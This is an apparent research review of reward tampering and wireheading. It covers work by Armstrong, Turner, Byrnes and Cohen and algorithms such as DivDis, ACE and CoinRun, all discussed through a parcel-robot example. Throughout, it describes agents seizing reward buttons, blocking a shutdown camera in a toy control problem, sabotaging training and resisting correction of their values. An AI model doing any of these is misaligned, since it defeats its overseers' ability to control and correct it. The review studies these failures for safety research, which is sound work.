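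The two statements also fit different agents. If the ticker is the executive's reward function, the takeover leaves nothing ambiguous. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* traces wireheading to this situation, in which the AI treats the signal as the actual reward, instead of information about the reward, and then gains control of the channel. An executive that treated the ticker as information would have at least two candidates for the reward to consider.

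Reconciling them this way has a drawback for Armstrong. If taking over the ticker is a correct extension, the training data can't show that it was an error, and the preference for a valuable company has to come from human judgement. He seems content with that, since he says in the interview that he isn't looking for every possible extension of human values, only for some that are adequate and survivable.

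He offers evidence that people can find such extensions. He says there is a fairly straight line from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women, although the men who wrote it did not intend that. But he is less confident when discussing the ticker, where he compares the takeover to contraception, which let people enjoy sex without having children. A survey taken before contraception would have found mixed opinions on whether this preserved what people valued. He suggests that what people call their true values may partly be a label they attach afterwards. If so, history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who judge an extension successful have usually grown up with it.

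### Why the agent would ask

At a 2022 conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, Gorman and Armstrong presented an example of an AI taking over its own reward channel and showed how value extrapolation, meaning concept extrapolation applied to goals, could combat it. A commenter on the announcement raised an objection that applies to the whole approach. In the scenario, training has shaped the AI to follow an external reward, which gives it an incentive to seize that reward. The proposed solution has the AI consider several possible rewards and ask humans which is best. The commenter asked where the decision to ask would come from if the AI still works as it did before.

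The objection is right about an ordinary reward maximiser. A parcel robot that wants a high count will press the button for 100 whether the firm replies "parcels" or "count", so it gains nothing by asking.

A robot that is uncertain about its goal is in a different position. Suppose it gives the world-state reading odds of 19 to 1. Without asking, it sorts and expects 8, since a press is worth only 0.05 × 100 = 5. If it can get a truthful answer first, it will press in the 5 percent of cases where the count was the goal and sort in the rest:

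0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6

The answer is worth 4.6 parcels to this robot, so the robot will use some working time to get it, provided the robot can't influence the answer.

The best reply to the commenter is therefore that designers must build the agent differently, so that reward only changes its beliefs about the goal, while it chooses actions by the goals it considers possible. Everitt and Hutter's agent, which has separate beliefs about rewards and about utility functions, is built this way. Armstrong has since conceded the point behind the objection. The second part of his 2026 restatement, *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice*, distinguishes an AI that knows which course humans would think best from one that follows it. He writes there that the ability to generalise values is no use inside the AI's mind unless its developers can build the result into its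 goals. In the discussion of *Value generalisation 2*, he was asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions meet its moral goals. He answered that this would come "by construction and by design", and cited existing work on pointing reinforcement learners at uncertain goals.

Concept extrapolation is a proposal for building agents, and it gives little reason to expect that an agent trained in the usual way will choose the task by itself. The parcel firm could use the training shifts to generate candidates, choose R_world, and then have the robot plan by it. If the firm instead kept training the robot on the counter, the robot might understand that the firm wanted parcels and still press the button.

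The commenter suggested a different design, in which the agent scores each plan by how well its whole process and outcome fit the informed preferences people have when the agent decides, not the ones they have later. Such an agent would gain nothing by changing those preferences afterwards or by seizing a channel that reports them. It would still need to estimate what people prefer in situations they have never considered, which is what Armstrong's methods are meant to do.

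## The case that a trained agent need not aim at its reward

Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes, two AI safety researchers, doubt that training an agent on reward makes it want reward. In their view, what the agent ends up wanting depends on which of its thoughts and habits the reward happened to strengthen. If they are right, nobody can infer from the parcel robot's training alone that it wants a high count or that it wants sorted parcels.

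### What reward does to a policy

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Such a parcel robot would rather press the button than sort parcels with the counter unplugged. Turner argues that training is unlikely to produce such an agent. In a note added in 2023, he limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without building an explicit model of the world.

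His argument starts from the mechanics of training. In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, taking action a in situation s and then receiving reward R changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. R determines how far the parameters move, but the formula doesn't put a representation of reward into the policy.

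A training update strengthens different computations depending on which ones produced the action. Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is probably processing the trash and the can, so the update strengthens something like "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Training could strengthen reward-seeking only if thoughts about reward were already helping to choose the robot's actions. Turner asks why an untrained robot would think about reward, any more than it would clean a blue room for the sake of the blue walls.

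Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would make it press more often, so less trash would reach the can. A robot that wants trash in cans therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent the same reason, and that this is why people usually don't wirehead.

Turner argues that although training selects for policies that get high reward, a trained agent need not aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. Evolution, for example, selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success at passing on one's genes, but produced people who mostly want other things. He also rejects the argument from convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms reach the best possible policy for their reward. Such an algorithm would eventually send an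 agent across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. But the theorems require far more exploration than a real agent can do, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the first policy. Lukas Finnveden added that this is especially likely if the reward always differs slightly from the task. The parcel robot's counter is perfect in training, so both policies earn the same reward and this advantage disappears. If the counter missed one dark parcel in ten, a robot aiming at the count would sort the pale parcels first and earn more. Human raters make similar mistakes, so Turner's answer is weaker for most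 real training than for the perfect measure in Cohen's thought experiment.

Turner expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as many people do, but not primarily. He also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by construction, would wirehead, but he doubts that real training leads towards anything like it. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by his essay, cites an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Agents that plan explicitly are the most likely examples.

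### Plans judged by learned values

Byrnes studies agents whose designers write the planning into the code. The agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* learns a model of the world and a value function, and carries out the plan that the value function rates highest. It can't use the true reward function to evaluate imagined plans, so it has to learn from the rewards it actually receives. After each reward, a simple rule adjusts the value function to shrink the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted.

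Byrnes compares this to an agent with desires and a simple-minded demon that keeps editing them to match the reward. The two together maximise reward, but the agent alone pursues whatever it currently desires.

The parcel robot can show how much depends on the order of learning. Suppose its value function is a weighted sum:

Value of a plan = w_n × parcels sorted + w_c × count

Both weights start at zero. After each shift, the update rule changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error and to the size of that weight's feature. Parcels and count are always equal in training, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 predicts the reward perfectly.

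| What the robot can perceive in training | w_n | w_c | Value of sorting | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels first, the count later | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Both from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 50 |
| The count first, parcels later | 0 | 1 | 8 | 100 |

Byrnes calls the effect in the first row "finders keepers". Once the robot correctly predicts its reward from parcels, no prediction error remains to drive further updates. The robot can then learn that the count predicts reward equally well without coming to want a high count. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

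In the middle row, a robot that perceives both parcels and count from the start gives them equal credit and presses the button, although its goal matches neither the signal reading nor the world-state reading. Real value functions are far more complicated than this sum, but the example shows that Byrnes's mechanism can, but need not, produce a robot that ignores the button.

He calls the question of whether a robot would grab its reward button complicated. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it cares only about reward. He expects a weak drive at most, because many other things in the agent's model of the world also receive credit.

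### The button and the wire

In an online discussion, Byrnes described an agent that gets reward whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. The agent can see the button, so it will probably come to want button presses and will seize the button if it can. A wire behind the wall connects the button to the agent's reward input. The agent knows that shorting the wire would produce the same reward, since it uses similar buttons and wires in its own projects. But it need not want to break open the wall, because its current value function favours button presses, and shorting the wire would damage the button and stop the agent from caring about it.

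If the agent did short the wire once, the unexpected reward would update its value function in favor of doing it again. The parcel robot in the first row of the table is equally vulnerable. Suppose someone bumps its arm against the test button, and it receives a reward of 100 after predicting 0. If the update corrects a tenth of that error, w_c rises to 0.1. The robot now values pressing the button at 10 and sorting at 8.8, so a single accident is enough to make it choose the button over sorting.

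Byrnes makes the same point about the red button in *Reward button alignment* (2025). An agent needs a few "hits" from the button before it wants the button pressed. A description isn't enough, just as hearing about a drug isn't enough to make someone addicted to it. He considers the resulting agent extremely dangerous, because a sufficiently capable one would seize the button and probably try to wipe out anyone who could interfere. So an agent can be indifferent to its reward signal and still behave much like the one in Cohen's argument.

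A critic in the discussion thought that this required an implausible amount of precision, because a dim agent would be satisfied with videos of button presses, and one slightly cleverer than intended would aim for the wire instead of the button. Byrnes replied that videos bring no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in them. He also doubted that merely understanding the wire would make an agent want it, any more than understanding how a drug works gets a person hooked on it.

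His reply holds only as long as the agent stays away from the wire. If the agent tried the wire, it would learn to prefer it as readily as it learned to ignore the videos. The agent keeps aiming at the button because its present values give it a reason not to try the wire.

### When the agent meets the option

This is why it matters so much whether an agent can tamper during training or only afterwards. Suppose a parcel robot trained with REINFORCE can reach the button from its first day and, while exploring, presses it on 1 shift in 100. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a single parameter for the log-odds of pressing, the first press multiplies those odds by about 2.7. After about six presses, the robot presses the button on more than half its shifts. If earlier training has left it with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing on any shift, it has about a 0.1 percent chance of pressing at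 all in the next 1,000 shifts.

Armstrong's block-pushing robot shows how training can reinforce interference. In *a toy model of the control problem* (2015), the robot moves around a small grid with six blocks and a hole. Its designers want one block in the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row, and a simple controller switches the robot off when the camera sees a block in the hole. One block in the hole produces the reward of 1 with a probability of 0.99, two blocks with a probability of 0.9999, and six with a probability of almost 1. To increase its chance of reward, the robot can park one block in front of the camera, push in the other blocks, and then push in the last one.

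The reward doesn't pass through the camera, so blocking the camera isn't strictly reward tampering, but training can reinforce both in the same way. Armstrong points out that a robot with no model of the controller could still learn to block the camera by trial and error. In *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017), he programmed a simplified version that calculates the value of every action in every state by working backwards from the rewards. Turner says real agents lack this exhaustive coverage. After 6 rounds of calculation, the robot gets one box into the hole and the camera stops it. After 17, it blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes, and after 20 it pushes in all of them.

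*DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a version that learns from experience with a neural network, starting with random actions and exploring less over time. Its programmers lowered the chance of reward for a block from 0.99 to 0.8 because the original value made learning very slow. The agent seemed to learn to push in a block within 3,000 actions, and to move a block into the bottom row first by 30,000. It was hard to tell what the network had learned, so this only suggests that it discovered the trick.

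Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do to the AI. By then it should have other values that count against pressing. One critic doubted that the order of training experiences matters so much, because a large network may contain all the competing hypotheses from the beginning. A piece of evidence would then have much the same effect whenever it arrives. The critic thought this more likely for language models than for reinforcement learning.

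Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. He had assumed that an agent would form its values before it learned about reward, but a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

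### Whether contraception is wireheading

Armstrong compared contraception to the takeover of the stock ticker. He wrote that contraception wireheaded a bundle of values, having children and enjoying sex, into enjoying sex alone. Turner objected that the two desires probably came from different kinds of past reinforcement. He reserves "wireheading" for pursuing the reinforcement itself, and saw no such mechanism in the contraception case.

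Armstrong and Turner are partly describing different training processes. If evolution is the trainer, contraception separates reproductive success from something that used to accompany it, which is the separation that interests Armstrong. If the trainer is the reward system in a person's brain, a couple using contraception want sex and each other's company, and needn't be thinking about reward at all. On that level Turner is right, and the example doesn't support the idea that trained agents seek their reward signal. It does show that a learned goal can survive when a new option disconnects it from what originally selected for it.

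The two also drew different lessons for AI. Turner wants to study how people learn values within a lifetime, because he thinks that process explains why they cope well with changes in their understanding. Armstrong is more interested in finding a general procedure that could go further than people do. He compared it to addition, which works for any numbers, whereas people grasp only very small numbers instinctively.

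### Cohen's reply

Later in the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds to Turner's position. He regards saying that a chess program just wants to win as the same claim as saying that it believes reward comes from winning. He prefers the second wording because it shows that the program needs an enormous inductive bias towards one account of its reward.

The two descriptions lead to the same behaviour until an experiment becomes possible. A robot that merely believes reward comes from parcels may press the button to check, as Cohen's argument predicts. A robot with weights of 1 on parcels and 0 on the count gives the press a value of 0, however many shifts lie ahead, because it places no value on finding out where reward comes from. Cohen could call this an extreme bias, but it can come from the order of training even if no designer put it in the prior.

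He also argues that such single-mindedness makes an agent less capable. Suppose a video game always puts the star that earns reward at the right-hand edge, and then a new level puts it on the left. A good player would try whichever goal seemed more plausible, the star or the edge, and adjust to the result. An agent already certain of one goal has failed to consider the alternatives. This argument is persuasive for a general assistant that must work out new tasks from feedback, but less so for a robot that will only ever sort parcels.

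Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and fairly dumb optimiser that learns only from real lives. He expects that, given enough generations, more people would explicitly maximise their genetic fitness. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can improve a policy faster by training it on imagined situations. It could prepare the policy for sperm banks and contraception before the policy had much real experience of either.

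This is a serious problem for Turner's advice, because a robot could practise pressing the button in its imagination while the real one was out of reach. But the algorithm would also have to imagine the reward. An imagined press earns 0 if the robot's reward model is based on parcels, so the practice reinforces sorting, but it earns 100 if the model is based on the count. Imagined training therefore strengthens whichever model the robot already favours, unless the designers' simulator contains a working copy of the counter.

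### Where extrapolation would have to start

If the parcel firm generates candidate goals from its training records, the robot's values don't affect those goals. But if the robot extends its own goal, it has to start from the values it learned in training. The robot in the middle row of the table would start from a goal that mixes parcels and count.

An agent could start with many goals besides mixtures. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. The same two properties make several similar goals plausible. Reflection may then change whatever goal the agent starts with, and *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that its account of training omits this effect.

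If Byrnes's red-button agent extended its goal to new situations, it might have to decide whether a press by a machine counts, or whether to build more buttons. These are real questions about its concept, but neither concerns the work that the button presses were supposed to reward.

Correcting the agent afterwards may be difficult. Byrnes expects that an agent that understands how training edits its desires will, by default, sabotage the training unless it has come to approve of it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarks that an AI might seize the reward button just to prevent unwanted changes to its values. The values that would keep a robot from pressing the button could also make it resist when the firm tries to correct its goal. The firm would therefore need to find out what the robot values, and extend or replace those values, while the robot still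 accepts changes.

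## Whether the world-state reading turns up as a candidate

"Sorted parcels" has to be on the list of candidates before anyone can choose it, whether the parcel firm extends the robot's goal or the robot extends it alone. An ordinary training run produces one answer and no sign that a second exists. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) examines a common safeguard, in which a system requests labels for the examples it is least sure about. The safeguard fails once the system has learned a misleading correlation, because the system is then highly confident across a large region where it is wrong and requests no labels there. A parcel robot that had learned only "high count" could likewise rate the button at 100 with complete confidence.

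Several research groups have built algorithms that produce a second interpretation of the training data, and these work fairly well on images. But the algorithms learn from examples in which the two features disagree, and a robot that can't yet reach its reward button has no examples in which the reward signal disagrees with the world state.

### Faces and words

In 2022 Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, turned his example of happy and sad faces into a public test called HappyFaces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes three sets of images. In the labelled set, as in his example, the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" on each image always matches the face. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word. The third set, used for scoring, contains equal numbers of each combination. An algorithm must produce one classifier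 for expressions and another for words, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because it leaves fewer images that can separate the two features.

An algorithm can score 0.75 by mostly random behaviour. For example, if both of its classifiers rely on the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time. At the release, Aligned AI's own methods had the best results, scoring 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaging 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. These scores are about 70% and 61% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score of 1.

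A commenter on the announcement thought the task was really clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and recognise two of them from the labelled set. It could then attach the remaining two groups to the labels in either of two ways, which gives the two classifiers. This seems right, and it shows how much depends on the unlabelled images, since the labels only identify which two groups to start from.

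Another commenter asked what would stop entrants from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only faces and the other only words. Aligned AI answered that this would be cheating, because the entrants would be using their own knowledge of what the features are. The first commenter replied that a buyer of a safety system would want it to contain such knowledge. Both have a point, since the parcel firm's engineers know about the counter and could write down "count" and "parcels" themselves, but would need an algorithm only for the splits they hadn't foreseen. Aligned AI said it had meant the test as a toy model of detecting such splits in systems already in use.

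### Two heads that must not predict each other

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that trains one neural network with several output heads, each making its own prediction from shared features. In the paper's running example, the labelled photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, so one head could learn to classify by animal and another by background. Those two heads would label a photo of a cow in a desert differently.

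Training minimises the sum of three terms:

Loss = Σ L_label(f_i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(f_i)

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) )

L_reg(f_i) = KL( p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y) )

L_label is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the labelled data, and every head must keep it low. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions ŷ_i and ŷ_j on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. L_reg stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled image the same label. The designers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂ and p(y), the mix of labels they expect.

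Independent predictions are better evidence than contradictory ones that the heads rely on different features. Lee and colleagues point out that a head trained to contradict its partner could use the same feature and reverse the answer.

But independence also ties the method to a mix rate of 50%, because two independent features that are each present half the time disagree in half of all images. At a mix rate of 10%, the word "HAPPY" makes a smile 90% likely, so a perfect expression classifier and a perfect word classifier are far from independent. They share about 0.53 bits of information, out of a possible 1. The loss therefore penalises the correct pair, and training can reduce that penalty by making one of the classifiers worse.

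DivDis does well when the mix rate is favourable. One test paired pictures of handwritten digits with photos of vehicles. In the labelled data, every 0 appeared beside a car and every 1 beside a truck. On a test set where digits and vehicles were uncorrelated, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. Another test used a subset of Waterbirds, a set of bird photos, in which every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled land bird was on land. Lee and colleagues measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, using a few extra labels to pick the better head, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. An earlier method, which pushes networks to respond to different parts of their training images, reached 33.4%.

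Training the same system several times is a poor way to find candidates. In a toy task with three features, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three. Similarly, training the parcel robot ten times might produce ten robots that value parcels and the count equally, and none that values only one of them.

### Confident disagreement on a few images

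*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces D-BAT, a related method that trains models to agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible elsewhere. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) requires less disagreement. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train the heads to disagree confidently, but only on the images where they already disagree most.

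The designers choose a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose they have 1,000 unlabelled faces and choose 10%, so that at least 50 images should show a smile with "SAD" and at least 50 the reverse. For every image, ACE multiplies head 1's probability of "sad" by head 2's probability of "happy". If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the image scores 0.42. ACE takes the 50 highest-scoring images and trains head 1 towards "sad" and head 2 towards "happy" on them. It does the same for the opposite disagreement, then recalculates the scores and repeats. Small initial differences between the heads grow until the heads have learned distinct concepts. The labelled images keep both heads accurate on the original task during this process.

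With 0 for "sad" and 1 for "happy", the penalty on unlabelled data is

L_T = (1/k) Σ_{i in A} [ℓ(0 | x_i, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x_i, θ₂)] + (1/k) Σ_{j in B} [ℓ(1 | x_j, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x_j, θ₂)]

A and B are the two sets of k images, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the heads, and ℓ is small when a head assigns high probability to the stated label. In practice, Daniels and colleagues select the images within each training batch and raise the lower bound gradually from zero.

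They prove at which mix rates each method gives the correct pair of concepts the lowest possible penalty. For two balanced features, the penalties on the correct pair are:

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE with a 10% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | above zero | above zero |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | above zero | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | above zero | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | above zero | 0 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

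A zero penalty for the correct pair doesn't guarantee that training will find it, since other pairs may also have zero penalty. Still, the experiments mostly followed the theory. Daniels and colleagues used six datasets with perfectly correlated features, five visual or geometric and one text, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a 10% bound did best at a mix rate of 10%, but its results got worse as the mix rate rose. ACE with a 50% bound did best at mix rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%.

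They also tested the original Waterbirds, whose labelled set includes some birds on the wrong background. The heads received labels only for the birds, so accuracy on backgrounds shows whether a second concept emerged:

| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9% | 74.0% |
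| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 90.7% |

ACE with the higher bound found both concepts, as the parcel firm would want. But the exceptions in this labelled set make the problem easier, and the parcel robot's records contain none. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses such exceptions directly. A trained network handles them with fragile, case-by-case rules, so a small change to the input flips its answer on them far more often than on ordinary examples. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and gave them more weight, which raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination from 57.3% to 80.8%.

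The choice of lower bound is a weakness of ACE. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on real photos, but they picked the cut-off using knowledge of the true mix rates.

The network matters as well as the data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied DivDis and D-BAT and found that moving from the best choice of network and pretraining to the second best could lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. With the labelled data fixed, they could choose unlabelled data that made one type of network succeed and another perform at chance, and other unlabelled data that reversed the result. Asking for more than two hypotheses didn't meaningfully improve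 the results. So a firm that ran such an algorithm and didn't see "sorted parcels" in the output couldn't conclude that its data ruled out that goal, and asking for more hypotheses might not help.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

Unlike a classifier, which only labels images, the robot has to act. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied ACE to an agent that plays a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids lava and monsters, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the rewards equally well.

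The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to random positions. The agent tended to run past the coin, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it. The ACE agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward, and stored what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each. ACE used these records and its original rewarded and unrewarded experiences to produce two reward functions, one for each goal. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two functions. Another version showed a person a typical high-scoring image for each function, learned which was right, and trained for 100,000 more steps on that function.

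| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

The random agent's score shows how often an agent gets the coin just by passing through the level. The standard agent scored 3.6 points higher than the random agent, and the ACE agent with one human answer scored 16.2 points higher. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, perhaps partly because lava and monsters ended some attempts. The result is good evidence that an algorithm can recover an intended goal that standard training missed, and that one answer from a person is then enough to select it.

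This result is weaker evidence about tampering. The coin and the wall are both parts of the game, so ACE had to choose between two states of the game world. The agent could not, in any level, see or change the number in the computer's memory that records the reward. The prudent agent also had an easier conflict to manage, since it could pick up the coin and then go right. A parcel robot that maximized the average of the count and the number of parcels would still go to the button.

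The researchers also supplied the levels that separated the two goals. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that he saw good progress with half of the 50 examples and that the company was aiming for "zero shot" learning, which would need no such examples.

### Which features come apart

An algorithm won't necessarily find "coin" and "wall" as candidates, even though they seem obvious to people, who already divide the game that way. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong explains why with a set of training images that each show one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But an algorithm could classify every image by checking only for the upper left curve of the top zero, or for any one of hundreds of other fragments.

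With the same labelled data, the unlabelled images determine which of these features are worth separating. If many of the unlabelled images show a zero above a one, or the reverse, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If they instead show digits with the left half of a zero and the right half of a one, the useful candidates are the left and right halves. Armstrong says he and his colleagues learned this from building image classifiers, and that an agent's model of the world can play the same role as the unlabelled images.

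Many goals besides the two readings fit the parcel robot's training. If every parcel at the old station weighed one kilogram, "kilograms sorted" fits the record as well. At a new station with parcels of mixed weights and no button within reach, the number of parcels would differ from the number of kilograms, but the count would still match the number of parcels. An algorithm with two heads might then return "number of parcels" and "weight of parcels", both goals about the world, and the firm would learn nothing about how the robot might treat a button. If the weights varied and the button was within reach, two heads could return either split. The commenter who described HappyFaces as clustering similarly said that preparing for every possible split might take more than two classifiers.

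### The length of a blockchain

If new data can split a goal into different versions, the splitting may never end. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this objection with the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions. The blockchain gets longer nearly every day, so nearly every day the world has a feature that no past data covered. For any goal, the past data fits both a version that stays the same when the chain reaches its next length and a version that reverses.

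Armstrong accepted that goals splinter constantly and that the number of possible extensions is huge and growing, but he denied that the number of useful and acceptable ones grows with it. He suggested combining extensions cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms, so that none dominates. Filan replied with a case where this fails. His wish for a high bank balance could be extended to always wanting it high, or to wanting it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. Past that length, the two extensions conflict completely, so no compromise exists.

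Armstrong conceded that cautious combination was a placeholder and didn't work for strictly opposed values. His better answer was that someone who really wanted a low balance after some date would have left evidence of it, perhaps by talking about cashing out. Without such evidence, Armstrong would ignore the reversal, just as people ignore "grue", a colour philosophers invented that means green until some date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green", but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue.

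The objection applies to the algorithms too. Suppose every unlabelled image carries a later date stamp than every labelled one. A head could read the word on the image and reverse its answer whenever the date is late. It would fit every label and contradict an ordinary word-reading head on every new image. D-BAT would not penalize this pair, and neither would ACE, which requires only enough confident disagreements. DivDis would penalize it as heavily as possible, because each head's answer determines the other's. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that heads can disagree based on unrelated features and still do well on the labelled data. In practice, the network's bias toward easily learned rules has to exclude such pairs, much as Armstrong's rule about evidence excludes them for an agent.

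Armstrong's reply rules out some goals for the parcel robot, such as "sort parcels until the button is within reach, then raise the count", which reverse for no reason that could have been inferred from the training data. But neither R_signal nor R_world changes what it rewards between the two stations, so the rule keeps both, and some other method has to choose between them.

### Before the robot can reach the button

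While the robot is still at its old station, count and parcels agree in every example, labelled or not, so the mix rate is zero. ACE's lower bound must then also be zero, which removes its penalty on unlabelled data, and the two heads learn the same labels. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis and D-BAT to fall to chance as the correlation in the unlabelled data becomes complete, because the right and wrong features then agree on every example.

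If the robot waits for data from pressing the button, the press may already have changed what it values by the time it can use that data, as in Byrnes's account of an agent that gets a few "hits" from its reward. To have the world-state reading available in time, the robot needs to predict cases of disagreement that it has never experienced. The HappyFaces announcement gives this as an ultimate aim, describing a method that can detect the ambiguity from a single image, which might itself be only a prediction.

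To do this, the parcel robot would need a model of the world that represents the count and the parcels as separate quantities. It must predict, from what it knows about buttons and counters, that a press would give a count of 100 with no parcels sorted. It should also predict failures in the other direction, such as a count of 0 with 8 parcels sorted when someone unplugs the cable. The algorithm must then treat these predictions as unlabelled examples. If it included the reward the robot expects from a press, it would learn the signal reading directly.

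With imagined data, unlike real data, the designers would know the mix rate and wouldn't have to guess a lower bound for ACE. For example, adding 100 imagined conflicts to 900 remembered shifts gives a mix rate of 10%.

The closest evidence that a model can generate its own conflicting cases comes from image generators. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on pictures whose features were perfectly correlated. These models create images by removing noise step by step, and they sometimes produced combinations absent from training, such as a heart in a colour that no training heart had. The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 of these generated images.

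An ordinary ensemble relied entirely on the easiest feature in each dataset. The table gives the share of networks that still relied on it after training for disagreement, with the range across five ways of measuring disagreement:

| Dataset and easiest feature | Disagreement on generated images | Disagreement on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes: colour | 89–96% | 84–99% |
| UTKFace portraits: ethnicity | 77–98% | 62–94% |
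| CelebA portraits: pale skin | 91–100% | 86–100% |

Generated images worked nearly as well as real ones in some cases, though neither worked very well. A list of candidates needs only one good member, so 5 or 10 networks out of 100 could be enough. But these candidates were weak, since the ensembles' accuracy on the neglected features rose by only about 3 to 8 percent on the coloured shapes.

The method is a doubtful model for the robot because it works only while the generators are imprecise. They produced new combinations partway through training, but with more training they reproduced the original data almost perfectly and the new combinations faded away. Likewise, a robot that got better only at predicting its own records would become more certain that count and parcels always match. The robot needs to understand the mechanism well enough to predict what happens when someone interferes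 with it.

In an online discussion of the CoinRun result, one commenter argued that any AI capable enough to be dangerous could notice when two hypotheses fit its data and devise a test to separate them, because doing science requires this. By this argument, the AI should do the same when it finds a coin in an unexpected place. The argument makes it likely that a capable agent could predict the effect of pressing a button. It doesn't show that the agent would use the prediction to question its goal, and an agent with a fixed objective would have no reason to do so.

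Other work reduces the need for extra data but does not yet fill this gap. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes training diverse ensembles without a separate unlabelled set, but the parcel robot's own records contain no cases where the count and the parcels disagree. Daniels and colleagues had some success running ACE on a benchmark of tampered measurements, but the unlabelled data there already included the tampering.

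None of these experiments has an agent predict a kind of tampering it has never seen and derive both readings from the prediction. A test could use a robot that learns how buttons work from other machines while its own test button is behind glass. Before removing the glass, the experimenters would run ACE on the robot's imagined presses and check whether one head tracks the count and the other tracks the parcels.

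## Tests in which the measurements are tampered with

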